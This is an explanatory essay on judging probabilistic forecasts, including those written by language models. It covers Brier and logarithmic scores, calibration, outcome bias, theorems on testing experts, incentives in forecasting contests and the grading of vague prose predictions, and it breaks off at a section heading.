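# Judging forecasts written by AI models before the outcome is known

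## What a forecast claims and what one miss shows

A forecast is a statement about an event whose outcome the forecaster does not yet know, with a stated or implied probability. Weather services have issued and graded forecasts for generations, and economists, intelligence analysts and players in forecasting tournaments do the same for other kinds of event. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now write forecasts too. They can produce a fluent page about an election or a drug trial in seconds, and readers have to decide how far to trust it long before anyone can check it. Most of the tools for that decision come from older work on human forecasters. These tools start from the principle, often missed in everyday judgement, that a forecast can differ from what happened and still have been a good forecast.

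Suppose a language model writes, a month before a two-candidate election, that candidate A will win, and gives A a 70% chance when a user asks for a number. Candidate B wins. The prediction "A will win" was false, but the result doesn't show that the 70% was wrong, because it left B a 30% chance, and events with a 30% chance happen often.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe such a case in the Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015). An online prediction market, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities, gave a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down the health-care law Obamacare. The court upheld the law, and the New York Times journalist David Leonhardt called the forecast "wrong". Tetlock and Gardner object that the market had also given the law a 25% chance of surviving, and that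 nobody can judge a single probabilistic forecast this way.

One miss doesn't prove a forecast wrong, but it is still some evidence. Suppose a model gave A a 70% chance and B 30%, a rival gave A 40% and B 60%, and B happened. The rival gave the outcome twice the probability the model did. This ratio of 2, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the outcome favours the rival's probabilities over the model's. A reader who began with no preference should now favour the rival at two to one. A reader who began at four to one for the model, because of its past record, should still favour it, but only at two to one. If A had happened, the ratio would have been 0.70 to 0.40, or 1.75, in the model's favour. One ordinary miss should therefore change a reader's view only a little, and only about how the model compares with an alternative. Without a rival forecast, a reader can't judge the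 model from the 30% it gave to B.

### A probability, a best guess and a single story

The model's forecast in the example contains two different statements. The 70% covers both possible results, while "A will win" is a best guess that names only the most probable one. In a race with five candidates, the leader may have only a 30% chance, so the best guess will be wrong more often than right, even though no other choice would do better. A reader who marks "A will win" as if it meant 100% is judging the forecast by a probability it did not include. Wilson, writing on the verification of weather forecasts, describes the same problem among human forecasters. When the rules require a yes or no, the forecaster has to issue 0% or 100%, which almost never matches what the forecaster believes.

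Unlike most human forecasters, a language model can write a different story each time it gets the same request. It usually chooses each next piece of text at random, in proportion to probabilities that it computes from the text so far. A may win after a strong final debate in one story, while B wins on a low turnout in another. The reader normally sees only one of the many futures that the model could have described.

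Most such texts will differ from events even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. If A's true chance of winning is 70%, and the model names A in 70% of its texts and B in 30%, a text names the actual winner with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. A single text is therefore wrong about the winner 42% of the time, while a writer who always named A would be wrong only 30% of the time. Errors become more likely as a story adds detail. If a story makes ten independent claims, about matters such as turnout, the margin or a resignation, and each has an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten come true is 0.8 to the tenth power, about 11%. Roughly nine in ten such stories contain at least one error. This figure is only a rough guide because the claims in a real story aren't independent, but a story can never be more probable than its least probable claim.

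Meteorologists encountered the problem of the single future long ago. Palmer (1999) argues in *Predicting uncertainty in forecasts of weather and climate* that no weather prediction is complete without a forecast of how predictable the situation is. Forecasters estimate this from an ensemble, which is many runs of the weather model that reflect their uncertainty about the starting conditions and the model itself, and they treat the spread of the runs as part of the forecast. A user of a language model can do something similar by generating a hundred texts and counting how often A wins. The count estimates how likely the model is to generate a text in which A wins. This probability may differ from the 70% the model gives when someone asks for a number, and both figures may be wrong.

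### Mismatches with other causes

Some forecasts are conditional. Suppose a model writes that house prices will rise by December if the central bank cuts interest rates in June, but the bank leaves rates alone and prices fall. The forecast applied only if the bank cut rates, so the fair course is to leave it unscored. If the model had instead written "After the June cut, house prices will rise", it would also have forecast the cut, and that forecast would have been wrong.

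A forecast can also change the behaviour that it predicts. Suppose a city reads a forecast that its hospitals will run out of beds in February, opens temporary wards, and has beds to spare. A reader judging the forecast has to decide whether it meant that beds would run out if nobody acted, which may have been correct, or simply that beds would run out. In the second case, a forecaster who knew that the city was reading failed to account for the city's response. *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention* (Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) models this situation formally, with a forecaster whose target depends partly on outside conditions and partly on what a policy-maker does.

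A miss can result from ambiguous wording in the forecast. In 1951, CIA analysts read "a serious possibility" as anything from 20% to 80%. A miss can also result from how the outcome was recorded. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the betting platform Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions in mistaken or disputed ways.

### Mismatches that count against a forecast

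A single miss is stronger evidence against a forecast that was nearly certain. Suppose the model had given A a 99% chance. It would then have given B a 1% chance, against the rival's 60%, and the likelihood ratio would be 60 instead of 2. That is about as much evidence as six misses of the milder kind, since six factors of two multiply to 64. The miss could still be bad luck, because things with a 1% chance do happen. But a forecaster who says 99% should be wrong in only about one such case in a hundred, so one failure is a reason to look for others.

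Neglecting available evidence is also a fault, whatever the outcome. If the model based its 70% for A on polls from the spring, when polls it could have looked up on the day of writing had B ahead, the forecast was careless even if A went on to win. To show this, a critic has to find out what the model could have known at the time and disregard everything that came later.

Luck explains a pattern of misses less well than it explains a single miss. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts the experts Tetlock studied with the weather forecasters Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler studied. The experts were often confident that something would happen when it didn't, or that it wouldn't when it did. When the weather forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained 70% of the time. One forecast from each group would not have been enough to show this difference.

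The misses must also be independent, and it takes many of them to tell apart two forecasters of similar skill. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who, in September 2024, answers a batch of questions about American politics and the economy in 2025. The presidential election of November 2024 affects many of the answers. A forecaster who guessed the election wrong may miss twenty questions, but those misses together are little more evidence than a single miss. Likewise, a forecaster who answered every question as if one election result were certain had a fair chance of ranking first.

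### Scores for probabilities

Researchers score each forecast numerically against its outcome so that they can add up the results over many events. If p is the probability that the forecaster gives to an event, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the Brier score is (p − y)², and lower is better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero.

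The table gives both scores for the election, using natural logarithms. The last column gives the average Brier score each forecaster would get over many elections in which A's true chance was 70%.

| Probability given to A | Brier score if A wins | Brier score if B wins | Log score if A wins | Log score if B wins | Average Brier score if A's true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.92 | −0.51 | 0.30 |
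| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 | 0.29 |

When B wins, the forecaster who said 40% scores better on both measures than the one who said 70%. The gap between their log scores is 0.69, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, 2. Over many elections of the same kind, the order reverses and 70% scores best. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the average Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is the uncertainty of the event itself, which no forecaster can remove. The first term is zero only when p equals q. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper.

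Plain accuracy is the share of questions on which the outcome the forecaster favoured came true. It is not strictly proper, because it gives a 51% forecast the same mark as a 99% forecast. Paleka and colleagues accept it as a sanity check on yes-or-no questions, but never as the main measure.

Calibration and discrimination are properties of a set of forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. They discriminate when they give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. A forecaster can have one without the other, as Paleka and colleagues illustrate with the election of a pope. In their example, there are 100 cardinals and a question about whether each will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because one in the hundred wins,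 but does not distinguish any cardinal from any other. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster discriminates better but is less well calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners win, not 10%.

Anyone who wanted to know who would be pope would still prefer the second list, and it also gets better proper scores. The average Brier score is about 0.0099 for the first forecaster and 0.0085 for the second, and the log scores, summed over the hundred questions, are about −5.6 and −3.2.

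The 1% in this example is a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. Base rates also limit what can be learned from an average score. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin-flip questions and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. A score of 0.10 is therefore impressive on coin-flip questions but poor on the 5% events.

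Mixing the two kinds of question also distorts comparisons between forecasters. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 rare-event questions. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips, and averages a Brier score of 0.125. Another has no insight into the rare events but improves the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster looks better, since lower scores are better. Forecasting skill therefore means accuracy beyond a stated baseline, such as the base rate or a crowd's forecast, that persists on new questions.

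### Murphy's three senses of a good forecast

Scores compare forecasts with outcomes, but people mean more than that when they call a forecast good. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three meanings.

A forecast is consistent if it matches the forecaster's own judgement. In Wilson's example of hedging, a forecaster who believes that rain has a 50% chance is inconsistent because they announce 20% in the hope of a better score. Proper scoring rules remove the motive to hedge. Murphy also called the common habit of leaving out uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency", in a passage that Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*.

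The judgement exists only in the forecaster's mind, so nobody else can assess consistency directly, as the review *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) points out. Brooks and Doswell (1996) had weather forecasts and observations to compare, but stated that they could say nothing about consistency. With a language model, it is not even clear what would count as the judgement. A user can compare the model's stated probability with the share of its generated stories in which A wins. A gap between the two shows that the model's outputs do not express one settled probability, but not which figure to believe.

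Forecast quality is how closely forecasts match what happened. The Brier and logarithmic scores, calibration and discrimination each describe a different aspect of it.

Value is the benefit that a decision maker gets from using the forecast. The verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but almost no value because everyone already expects clear skies there. Value also depends on whether the user can act on the forecast, as *Predictability past predictability present* notes of severe weather. In the election example, a company that read "70% for A" might have made a cheap plan for a win by B and benefited from it when B won. A company that read only "A will win" would have had no reason to make that plan, and relying on the forecast would have hurt it.

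The three senses are connected. Murphy showed by example that a forecast's consistency affects both its quality and its value. He also reported that a forecast can improve on a single measure of quality and yet become less valuable to the person who relies on it.

### Outcome bias

Even readers who accept all this find it hard to apply once they know how things turned out. Psychologists call this outcome bias. People rate the thinking behind the same decision as better or worse depending on a result that the decision maker could not have foreseen. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) is the standard evidence. It reports five experiments in which people, mostly undergraduates, read about a choice, the odds that the decision maker faced, and the result. Readers were given all the relevant information that the decision maker had, so the result added nothing about the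 quality of the thinking, and any effect it had on the ratings was an error.

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performs a heart bypass that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, though 8% of patients die from the operation. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70. Each student saw both versions, and many remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, which probably shrank the effect. When the experimenters later asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count, seven said no, but those seven had shown the bias too.

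The later experiments tested ways of explaining the result away:

- Perhaps a death simply draws attention to the arguments against operating. In the second experiment 41 students also rated how much each argument mattered. Their ratings shifted with the outcome when a physician had decided, but not when the patient had, so attention explains part of the effect at most.
- Perhaps the students suspected that the physician knew something more. The third experiment replaced medicine with gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man turns down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also marked people down for refusing a gamble that would have paid.
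- Perhaps "a good decision" just means one that ended well. In the fourth experiment the analysis left out the ratings of anyone who thought that the outcome ought to count. Success still raised the ratings of the decision, and of the physician's future competence.

The fifth experiment paired a weaker decision with a good outcome and a sensible decision with a bad one. Each of 111 members of a class on decision making read only one version of a story in which a fellow student picks a deck of cards for both of them. A red card wins each of them $20. One deck is half red, and the other is a mystery deck of unknown mix. In two of the versions, the student tries the mystery deck first and then switches to the half-red deck. Switching is the weaker move after a red card, because that card suggests that the mystery deck holds many more red cards. After a black card, switching is sensible. When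 the student won both times, 13 readers became more willing to let that student choose for them again and 1 became less willing. When the student lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

These samples were small, but the central result has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one outcome. Evaluations of the decision differed between success and failure by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original study. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64.

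In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found a related error in how people judge probabilities. People who know an outcome overestimate the probability that others would have given it without knowing it. Baron and Hershey call this hindsight bias and expect the two errors to reinforce each other outside the laboratory. After B wins, a reader is likely to feel that B's chances were always good, and then to blame the model for a 70% forecast that was reasonable at the time.

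These experiments all concern decisions, so applying them to forecasts is an inference, though a small one, because the gambles came with stated odds, much as a forecast does. A more important difference is that the participants knew everything the decision maker knew, while a person reading a language model's forecast usually does not know which documents the model drew on or how it weighed them. Baron and Hershey say explicitly that the outcome is legitimate evidence in such a case, since a bad result makes bad thinking somewhat more likely. The error is to give the outcome more weight than the likelihood ratio allows. They also say that knowing about the bias does not remove it, and they suggest reconsidering the choice from the decision maker's position at the time. For the election, that means collecting the polls that existed on the day the model wrote its forecast and checking whether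 they supported 70%.

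## What a record of outcomes can prove in theory

Few readers can reconstruct the evidence behind every forecast, but past scores are easier to find. Even a long run of good scores is limited evidence of skill, partly for mathematical reasons. It takes hundreds of questions to distinguish two forecasters of similar ability, and a forecaster who knows nothing about a subject can still pass many tests meant to detect ignorance.

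### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and announces p. With probability q the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − p)². Otherwise the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the announcement, and it is smallest when p equals q, so the Brier score is proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% but announces 60% scores 0.01 worse on average than if they had announced 70%.

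Small changes to the scoring can destroy this property. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found such a flaw at Good Judgment Open, a public website whose best performers can become superforecasters. The site averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days a question stayed open. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time, and the question otherwise closes as "no" after a year. The first two weeks make up the whole record if the event happens and the question closes early, but only 2/52 of it otherwise. A forecast of x during those weeks then has an expected score of 0.1(1 − x)² + 0.9 × (2/52)x². Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when x is 74%, so the forecaster does best by announcing 74% while believing 10%. The site could fix this by giving less weight to questions that close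 early. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the problem and that its in-house platform for superforecasters used a proper rule.

Errors in recording outcomes also reward dishonest forecasts. Paleka and colleagues analyse a set of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If 5% of the outcomes are recorded wrongly, their formula implies that a forecaster gets the best average logarithmic score by never giving a probability below about 9% or above about 91%.

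### How many questions separate two forecasters

Let two forecasters give an event the probabilities a and b, let q be its true chance, and let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Their Brier scores differ by

(a − y)² − (b − y)² = a² − b² − 2(a − b)y.

The mean of this difference is (a − q)² − (b − q)². Only the last term depends on y, which has variance q(1 − q), so the variance of the difference is 4(a − b)²q(1 − q).

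Suppose every event has a true chance of 70%, one forecaster always says 60%, and the other always says 70%. The second forecaster's advantage averages only 0.01 per question, while the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.09. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting the advantage, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the forecasters are equally good, needs about 660 independent questions. This comes from (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0084 / 0.01², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%.

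The number of questions needed falls quickly as the gap widens. The researcher needs about 165 questions if the weaker forecaster says 50%, but more than 2,600 if that forecaster says 65%. No number of questions would separate a forecaster who says 60% from one who says 80%, because both are ten points from the truth and equally good. In practice nobody knows q, so researchers estimate the variance from the differences they observe. Given these figures, it is less surprising that one comparison could not fully rank nine AI agents with 1,430 questions.

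The calculation assumes independent outcomes. If the score differences on every pair of n questions have correlation ρ, the n questions carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, 660 questions are equivalent to about 87 independent ones, and no number of questions can be equivalent to more than 100. Real questions more often come in clusters with a common cause, such as an election or a recession. If they fall into groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.2 inside each group and none between groups, the researcher needs 4.8 times as many questions, or nearly 3,200 instead of 660.

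### Murphy's three parts of the Brier score

An average score can hide very different strengths and weaknesses. In 1973 Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who distinguished the three senses of a good forecast, published a way to split it. The analyst groups the questions by the probability the forecaster stated. Call that probability f, call the frequency of the event within the group h_f, and call its frequency over all questions h. Then

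average Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average of (f − h_f)² over the questions. It measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the average of (h_f − h)² and measures discrimination. It is high when the forecaster sorts events into groups with very different frequencies. Uncertainty is h(1 − h), which depends only on the events.

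The derivation uses the same algebra as the proof of properness. Within a group, the average score is (f − h_f)² + h_f(1 − h_f). Averaged over all the groups, the first term is reliability, and the second is h(1 − h) minus the average of (h_f − h)², which is uncertainty minus resolution.

The split explains why, in the example of the 100 cardinals, the forecaster who picked out five front-runners was better despite being less well calibrated.

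| Forecaster | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Uncertainty | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every cardinal | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 10% for five, 0.5% for the rest | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

The second forecaster loses 0.0005 through miscalibration but gains almost four times as much through discrimination. The miscalibration is also partly due to the small sample. At most one of the five front-runners could become pope, so the frequency in their group had to be 0% or 20% and could not match the stated 10%. Larger groups have the same problem to a lesser degree. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% on 20 independent questions will typically see a frequency about ten points away from 70%, so a gap of that size is not evidence of miscalibration.

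### Why scores from different question sets don't compare

Because of the uncertainty term, an average Brier score means little without the base rate of the questions. Even sets with the same base rate can differ in difficulty. If published evidence already makes half the events in a set certain and the other half impossible, the set has a base rate of 50%, the same as a set of coin flips. Yet an informed forecaster can score 0 on the first set and no better than 0.25 on the coin flips. Tournaments in which people answer different questions therefore need to adjust scores for difficulty.

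Forecasters who choose their own questions can exploit these differences. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster whose average Brier score is p(1 − p) should skip every event with a probability between p and 1 − p, even when the forecaster knows that probability exactly. If the average is 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8), the forecaster should expect any event with a probability between 20% and 80% to make it worse. Organisers can remove the incentive by requiring an answer to every question, or by entering the crowd's median forecast for any question a forecaster skips.

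### Calibration without knowledge

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes a place where dry and rainy days alternate. A forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated there, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A forecaster who says 10% on dry days and 90% on rainy days is much more useful but less well calibrated.

In this example the forecaster at least needs to know that it rains half the time. In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that even this much is unnecessary. Some forecasting procedures become calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of weather, including one chosen by an opponent who has seen all the earlier forecasts. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, many editors turned the paper down on the ground that the result "cannot be true". Hart's own proof uses a game:

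1. Each day for a fixed number of days, the forecaster announces 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, while an opponent, the "rainmaker", chooses rain or no rain. Both may choose at random, and both remember all the earlier days. At the end, the forecaster's loss is the average gap between the announced probabilities and the frequencies of rain on the days they were announced.
2. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%. On the days with an announcement of 70%, the true chance lies between 65% and 75%. Over enough such days, luck moves the frequency of rain by at most another five points or so, to somewhere between 60% and 80%.
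3. Every strategy the rainmaker might use therefore has a reply that keeps the loss to about ten percentage points, provided that the forecaster knows the strategy in advance.
4. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers games with finitely many strategies in which players may randomise. It implies that if each of the rainmaker's strategies has a reply this good, one randomised strategy is this good against all of them. The forecaster can use it without knowing anything about the rainmaker.

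The last step is surprising because the same reasoning fails in ordinary life. As Hart remarks, every child has a mother, but no woman is the mother of all children. The step works only if the forecaster randomises. If the rainmaker could predict each announcement, it could make it rain whenever the forecaster was about to say less than 50% and keep it dry otherwise, and every forecast would be wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

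Hart also shows that the forecaster can get the expected calibration error down to 1/N or less in N³ days. A thousand days are therefore enough to bring the error down to ten percentage points, and a million to bring it down to one percentage point.

Forecasts produced in this way may contain little information. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an expert who does know the probabilities but wants to influence a decision maker. It proves that the expert can pass a calibration test with forecasts that are correct on average but less informative than the truth. If the chance of rain is 90% on half the days and 10% on the others, an expert who always says 50% will pass. In Murphy's terms, these forecasts have perfect reliability and zero resolution.

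### Every finite test has the same weakness

A forecaster who knows nothing about what produces the outcomes can also pass tests more sophisticated than calibration. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) shows this for any test that meets two reasonable conditions. The test must reach a verdict after a finite number of forecasts, and it must be very likely to pass anyone who announces the true probabilities, whatever they are. For any such test, some randomised strategy has the same high chance of passing on every possible sequence of outcomes.

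The proof again uses a game, now between the forecaster and Nature, which the forecaster wins by passing the test. Nature's strategy is a probability distribution over sequences of outcomes. A forecaster who knew this distribution could calculate and announce the true probability of each next event, and would probably pass because the test is designed to pass anyone who does this. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy Nature could use. A more general minimax theorem, due to Fan, then shows that one strategy works against all of them. This means that requiring the test to pass honest experts also makes it possible for ignorant forecasters to pass.

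Keeping the test secret doesn't help in this setting. Foster and Vohra point out that the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known tests, and that this mixture also satisfies Sandroni's conditions.

A proper score doesn't solve the problem by itself either. To pass only forecasters whose average score is as good as possible, a tester would have to know in advance how predictable the events were. An average Brier score of 0.21 is the best anyone can expect if every event has a true chance of 70%, but it is poor if the available evidence was enough to determine most of the outcomes beforehand. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate one forecaster against an unknown truth.

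### Comparing two forecasters

Sandroni's result does not apply when a tester compares two experts and one of them is informed. *Comparative testing of experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that a simple test can then identify which expert knows the true probabilities. The tester multiplies the probabilities that each expert gave to what happened and compares the two products. Their ratio is the likelihood ratio for the whole record. If the informed expert says 70%, correctly, and the other says 50%, the ratio after 100 independent events is typically about 3,700 to 1 in favour of the informed expert. The number of events needed for a given degree of certainty has a fixed limit, whatever strategy the uninformed expert uses, unless that expert announces probabilities close to the true ones nearly all the time.

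In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) reach a similar result by extending calibration. Their test compares two experts on the occasions when they disagree, for example when one gave a 40% chance of higher unemployment and the other gave 30%. Unemployment can't rise on both 40% and 30% of those occasions, so if the disagreement keeps recurring, at least one expert must fail. An expert who knows the true probabilities always passes in the long run, while an uninformed one fails for all but a "small" set of possible truths. "Small" is a technical term from topology here, and a set that is small in this sense isn't necessarily improbable.

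These guarantees weaken if none of the forecasters knows the truth. The less bad of the two then wins the product test. Feinberg and Stewart offer a stricter version of their test that two ignorant experts can almost never both pass, but it sometimes fails a genuine expert. A comparison therefore shows which forecaster did better, but not whether the winner's probabilities were right.

### Limits on computation, and other exceptions

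Sandroni's theorem guarantees that a strategy exists, but carrying it out may be computationally infeasible. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, show this with a test that runs quickly. Some possible sequences of outcomes encode a large number followed by its factors, and on these sequences the test fails any forecaster who did not give the correct factors a high probability. A forecaster who knows how the sequence is generated knows the factors, but an ignorant forecaster would have to compute them, and no efficient method for doing so on an ordinary computer is known. Chung, Lui and Pass, in *Can theories be tested?*, show that computational limits don't rescue testing in every case, by proving an incompleteness theorem for one basic form of the problem, in which an efficient algorithm produces the outcomes.

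Other exceptions relax one of Sandroni's conditions. Stewart shows that effective testing is generally possible if the tester starts with beliefs about how the events arise and accepts that a true expert will occasionally fail. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payment depends on the outcome, and judges forecasters by whether they would accept it. According to *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008), tests that no ignorant forecaster can pass exist, but they have to use the predictions the forecaster would have made if events had gone differently. Human experts rarely supply these. A researcher can ask a language model for them, at least for a few alternative histories, but the theoretical tests require far more.

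### What the theorems mean for an ordinary record

The theorems limit what passing a test can prove, but they don't weaken the evidence from failing one. Foster and Vohra quote Philip Tetlock's finding that optimistic experts gave a 65% probability to favourable scenarios that came true 15% of the time, while pessimistic experts gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. Gaps that large over many forecasts are strong evidence of bad judgement.

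The calibration strategy also requires the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast, and to keep going for a long time. Many records don't meet these conditions. A language model that answers 500 questions in one afternoon without learning any of the outcomes can't be following the strategy, so good calibration on such a batch has another explanation, such as knowledge of the base rates.

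Most users want to know whether a forecaster beats a sensible baseline. Proper scores are a good way to test this, provided the baseline is well calibrated. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2022) describes a way to beat another forecaster's Brier score by the amount that forecaster loses through miscalibration. If a rival's 70% forecasts keep coming true only half the time, anyone who can see them can forecast 50% instead and score 0.04 better per question on average, without knowing anything about the events. A model that beats a badly calibrated crowd may only have corrected the crowd's miscalibration.

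### Contests for first place

Even a proper score stops rewarding honesty when the prize depends on rank. A forecaster who wants to come first needs an unusually good score, and it doesn't matter how bad the score is otherwise. The forecaster can therefore have a better chance of winning by giving riskier forecasts than they believe, even though this worsens their average score.

Sempere and Lawsen measured the effect in simulations. In a contest with five questions and 30 other players, a forecaster who knew the exact probability distribution behind every answer finished in the top three 13.46% of the time. Misreporting one answer raised this to 16.2%, and misreporting two to 17.3%. Another simulation had ten yes-or-no questions and four kinds of player. The players who reached the top five most often were skilled forecasters who randomly changed their answer closest to 50% to either 0%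 or 100%. Skilled forecasters who reported honestly got there least often, behind even the unskilled players, whose large errors were sometimes lucky.

The questions in those simulations were independent, so adding more of them reduced the advantage of gambling. Adding questions does not reduce it when the answers share a cause, as with the questions about 2025 that depended on who won the 2024 presidential election. An honest forecaster estimates the answers under each winner and averages them, while a gambler answers as if one candidate were certain to win.

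Paleka and colleagues analyze a simplified version in which a hidden fair coin replaces the election. If it lands heads, each later event has a two-thirds chance of happening, and if it lands tails, each has a one-third chance. The honest forecast for every event is 50%, which earns an average logarithmic score of −0.69 per question either way. A gambler who always says two-thirds expects −0.64 after heads and −0.87 after tails, an average of about −0.75, which is worse than the honest forecaster's score. But if another gambler always says one-third, then in a long enough contest one of the two gamblers will almost certainly come first and the honest forecaster second, and adding questions makes this more certain.

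Some contestants do this on purpose. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, whom Paleka and colleagues quote, admitted to structuring the answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. A ranking of language models can be distorted in the same way even if nobody intends it. If developers test dozens of models with different biases, the ones that happened to lean towards the actual election winner will rank highest, and their scores will overstate their skill. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models make consistent bets of this kind, since the models' answers to related questions often conflict.

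Sempere and Lawsen suggest awarding prizes by a lottery in which a better score earns more tickets, so that any improvement in a forecaster's expected score raises the chance of winning. Paleka and colleagues recommend basing rankings on several separate periods, each with its own questions and forecast date. A bet on the 2024 election can then help a forecaster in only one period.

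## Grading predictions written in ordinary prose

The Brier and logarithmic scores require a stated probability and an undisputed outcome. Most written forecasts provide neither. An analyst writes that something is "likely" to happen "in the coming months", and a language model writes in much the same way unless asked for a number. Researchers have still scored large archives of such prose. This requires several decisions about what each sentence meant, and those decisions can affect the score more than the forecaster's skill does.

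### One sentence, two scores

Suppose an analyst writes on 1 March: "If the new government survives, it is likely to agree a ceasefire with the rebels in the coming months." The government stays in office. On 20 June the two sides sign a truce for the north of the country, but fighting continues in the south. Two careful readers, Ana and Ben, score the sentence.

1. They pick out the claims. Both find one, about the ceasefire. The analyst did not predict that the government would survive, so its survival earns no credit.
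2. They fix the deadline and the conditions. Ana takes "the coming months" to end on 31 May, and Ben takes it to end on 31 August. Both treat the "if" as a condition, so they would have left the forecast unscored if the government had fallen.
3. They decide what counts as the event. Ana requires a halt to fighting across the country. Ben accepts any signed truce.
4. They turn "likely" into a number. Ana chooses 80% and Ben 65%.
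5. They give these rules to graders who look up what happened. Under Ana's rules there was no ceasefire, and under Ben's there was.

The table shows the Brier score for each combination of number and verdict.

| Number for "likely" | Verdict: no ceasefire | Verdict: ceasefire |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Ana gives the forecast a score of 0.64 and Ben gives it 0.12. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, so Ana concludes that the analyst did much worse than a coin flip and Ben concludes that the analyst did much better. The verdict affects the score more than the vague probability does. Changing the verdict moves the score by 0.30 or 0.60, depending on the probability, while swapping 65% for 80% moves it by 0.08 or 0.22, depending on the verdict.

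Ana and Ben should settle steps 1 to 4 before either learns the outcome. Otherwise hindsight bias is likely to influence which deadline seems natural. The graders in step 5 should not see the probability, since a grader who knows the analyst was confident may strain to find a hit or a miss.

Studies of this kind usually report how often their graders agreed, but this figure can make the grading look more reliable than it is. If two graders each mark 80% of claims as true, they will agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Graders who agreed on 84% of these claims would have a kappa of (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, which is only moderate.

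One grader is rarely enough to judge a prediction written in ordinary prose. The editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describes a study by Marcoci and colleagues, who asked raters to judge whether intelligence reports met the official US standards for analysis. Single raters were unreliable, and dependable ratings required at least three people. The raters were judging quality rather than outcomes, but grading vague predictions requires similar interpretation.

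### What readers take "likely" to mean

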